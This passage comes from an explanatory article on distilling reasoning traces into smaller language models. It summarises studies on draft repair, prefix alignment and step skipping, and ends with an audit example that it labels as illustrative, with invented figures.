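Starting from the draft made a 20-point difference on 2Wiki, which supports fitting demonstrations to the learner. Testing only on MuSiQue would have hidden most of this difference, because training on answers alone did nearly as well there. A developer who tests only on questions like those in training could easily conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

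The smaller differences are less certain. Revising drafts that were already correct appears to add 4.9 points on 2Wiki, even though the teacher changed only about 1% of their tokens, compared with 30% in the drafts it repaired. These small edits may sometimes remove a damaging mistake, but part of the gain could also be chance variation between training runs. The choice of teacher also mattered. Two teachers that repaired almost the same share of wrong drafts produced students that scored 62.4% and 68.6% on 2Wiki.

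Of 1,625 drafts with wrong answers, 621 (38%) could not be repaired. They never led the copy of the student to the right answer, so the researchers trained on the answer alone for those questions. The repaired drafts may still contain false steps, because the copy could see the question and the passages and might have found the right answer anyway.

### Keeping only the opening of a trace

A long trace may start in a way the student can follow and then digress. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes keeping only as much of the teacher's opening as the student needs. The student reads part of a trace and judges whether it contains enough to solve the problem. For a trace of 100 sentences, the method tests the first 50, then the first 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. This takes about seven checks per trace,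 compared with roughly 140 to 150 without halving.

The student then continues from the chosen opening, and a program checks its final answer. If the answer is right, the teacher's opening and the student's continuation together become a demonstration, so the method combines imitation with practice.

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and the training set had 1,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy of two students on four sets of math problems.

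| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| Full traces | 36.0 | 48.3 |
| First 32 tokens | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Chosen opening only | 35.9 | 46.8 |
| Student's continuation only | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| Opening and continuation | 39.6 | 51.1 |

Training on the chosen opening alone was no better than training on the full trace, and it left Qwen3-8B slightly worse than before training. A student trained on unfinished solutions may learn to stop before reaching an answer. Adding the continuation solved this, and the combined text was still about 40% shorter than the original trace.

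The evidence that the combined text beats full traces is thin, however. Two of the four test sets have 30 problems each. Four problems in those two sets account for 3.3 points of Qwen2.5-7B's 3.7-point average gain over full traces, while its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 75.6% to 75.8%. Qwen3-8B gained most on a set of 83 problems, solving about six more. Two other students, with 3 and 14 billion parameters, also did better with the combined text, so luck is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

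Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small students may be poor judges of whether an opening is enough. The search also assumes that if one opening is enough, any longer one is too, which can fail if the teacher then tries something that confuses the student. Having the student continue from each opening and checking its answers, as prefix recovery does, would be more reliable but slower.

### When to take steps away

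Human learners eventually need to solve problems without seeing the full solution. The psychologists Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson studied fading, which removes the solution gradually. The first example shows every line. The second leaves the last line for the learner to supply, the third leaves the last two, and so on until only the problem remains. For 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18, the learner would first find x = 4 from x + 3 = 7, later find both of those lines, and finally start from the equation alone. In their experiments, learners taught this way generally did better on similar problems than those who alternated between complete examples and unaided problems.

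In fading, unlike in a demonstration that skips steps, the learner knows a line is missing and has to produce it. Fine-tuning a language model on the shortened text would teach it to leave the line out. A closer equivalent to fading would be to give the model the first lines, have it write the rest, and check the result. The study that used continuations from a teacher's opening came close to this, but it did not withdraw the help gradually.

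A model can still learn to skip lines safely under some conditions. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024), Liu, Guo and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), on three tasks: algebra in arbitrary symbols, based on the task Blessing and Anderson had given to people; adding numbers digit by digit; and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns.

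The researchers first trained each model on full solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps". They then asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps, added the shorter solutions that reached the right answer to the full ones, and trained again. After five rounds, they trained a fresh model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use.

On algebra, only 8% of Llama's first attempts to save a step were right, but by the end more than 90% of its shortened solutions were right. On the other two tasks, the models had to start from some solutions that the researchers had shortened by hand, for example by dropping a left turn and a right turn that cancel out.

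The table compares training on full solutions with training on the final mixture. The "longer" and "longest" problems are all longer than any in the training set. For directions, for instance, training problems had at most 10 turns, "longer" problems had 11 to 20, and "longest" problems had 21 to 30.

| Model and task | Steps, familiar problems | Accuracy, familiar (%) | Accuracy, longer (%) | Accuracy, longest (%) |
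|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, algebra | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9 → 99.8 | 85.9 → 90.7 | 7.9 → 8.1 |
| Llama 2, addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100 → 99.2 | 0.1 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.8 |
| Llama 2, directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100 → 100 | 90.0 → 89.3 | 42.0 → 51.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, algebra | 3.19 → 2.75 | 99.6 → 99.9 | 98.0 → 99.0 | 4.1 → 11.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, addition | 2.86 → 2.08 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 35.9 → 46.6 | 5.4 → 15.0 |
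| Phi-3-mini, directions | 7.01 → 6.12 | 99.8 → 99.7 | 91.5 → 93.7 | 62.7 → 73.9 |

The models used 8% to 49% fewer steps on familiar problems with almost no loss of accuracy, and their accuracy on harder problems usually improved. Training for longer on the full solutions alone didn't produce the same gains. But accuracy on the harder problems often remained very low, and it varied a lot between runs, sometimes by more than 10 points.

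Random deletion had made the student much worse in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but here nearly all the shortened solutions came from the student itself, and a program had confirmed that they led to the right answer. The student also kept seeing full solutions, which improved its accuracy. Phi-3-mini got 93.7% of the longer problems right after training only on the shortened algebra solutions, 98.0% after training only on full solutions, and 99.0% after training on both.

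The method did not work well on ordinary word problems. On GSM8K problems that need at most four steps, the average number of steps fell only from 4.23 to 4.15 over two rounds, and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.5%. On longer problems, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.8%. Liu and colleagues found frequent errors in the shortened solutions and suggest that many of these problems need the whole chain of steps. Lines in a word problem are harder to merge than two turns or two columns of digits, because a line often introduces a new fact or quantity.

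More recent studies also find that the benefit of shortening depends on the problem. The group that kept the openings of teachers' traces tried cutting every trace at a fixed percentage. Keeping more of each trace tended to help on the difficult AIME problems and hurt on the easier MATH set. Kim, Jung and colleagues' small students benefited from shorter solutions mainly because more of their answers fitted within the token limit.

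It therefore seems safest to teach a student to skip steps only after it can reliably solve that type of problem in full, and to keep full solutions in the training set. A model that will teach or report to a weaker one should still be able to write out the intermediate steps.

### A worked audit of 1,000 demonstrations

The following scheme shows how a developer might choose among these repairs. It is an illustration, with invented results and arbitrary thresholds.

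The developer runs the prefix-recovery test on 1,000 correct traces from a strong model. Four continuations from each of three points make 12 per trace and 12,000 in all. The developer then applies these rules in order, stopping at the first that fits:

| Result for the trace | Example: successes out of 4 after 25%, 50%, 75% | Action | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 successes after 25% | 3, 4, 4 | Leave to practice | 420 |
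| At most 1 success after 75% | 0, 0, 1 | Rewrite | 120 |
| A rise of 3 or more from one point to the next | 0, 0, 4 | Fill in | 150 |
| Anything else | 1, 2, 4 | Keep | 310 |

The student needs little help with the 420 traces left to practice, so it can probably learn more from its own attempts. A few attempts with no opening would confirm this. In the 310 traces that the developer keeps, the student's success rises gradually as it reads more of each trace, which suggests that it can follow the reasoning but couldn't have produced all of it.

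A sudden rise may mean that the teacher skipped a step or that the teacher wrote out a hard one in full. To tell these apart, the developer has a gap-filling model propose the missing line and inserts it where the rise occurs. In a second copy, she inserts a sentence of similar length that only restates an earlier line. She cuts off both copies just after the insertion, and the student writes 16 continuations from each. For 150 traces, that adds 4,800 samples.

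Suppose the student succeeds 13 times out of 16 with the new line and twice with the filler. The trace was probably missing that line, so the developer adds it. If the student succeeds about twice with either, the line doesn't help, and the developer marks the trace for rewriting. If 90 of the 150 traces pass this test, the developer adds the other 60 to the 120 already marked for rewriting, which makes 180.

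The teacher starts from the student's draft for these problems and can cut dead ends the student would learn nothing from. If the same proportion failed here as in *Beyond the Answer*, about 70 of the 180 would remain unusable. The developer could set those problems aside until the student has improved on easier ones.

Four continuations are too few to sort every trace correctly. If a student has an even chance of success after 25% of a trace, at least three of the four continuations will succeed 31% of the time, and the developer will wrongly leave those traces to practice. If the student has an even chance at all three points, about 5% of traces will show a sudden rise by luck, and the developer will wrongly put them under "fill in". Sampling more continuations for traces near the thresholds would catch many of these mistakes.

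The audit also checks only final answers. If people or other models will rely on the student's reasoning, the developer needs to check each step of every trace she keeps, fills in or rewrites. She should then train one copy of the student on the sorted set and another on the original 1,000 traces, with the same amount of computation, and compare them on problems neither has seen.
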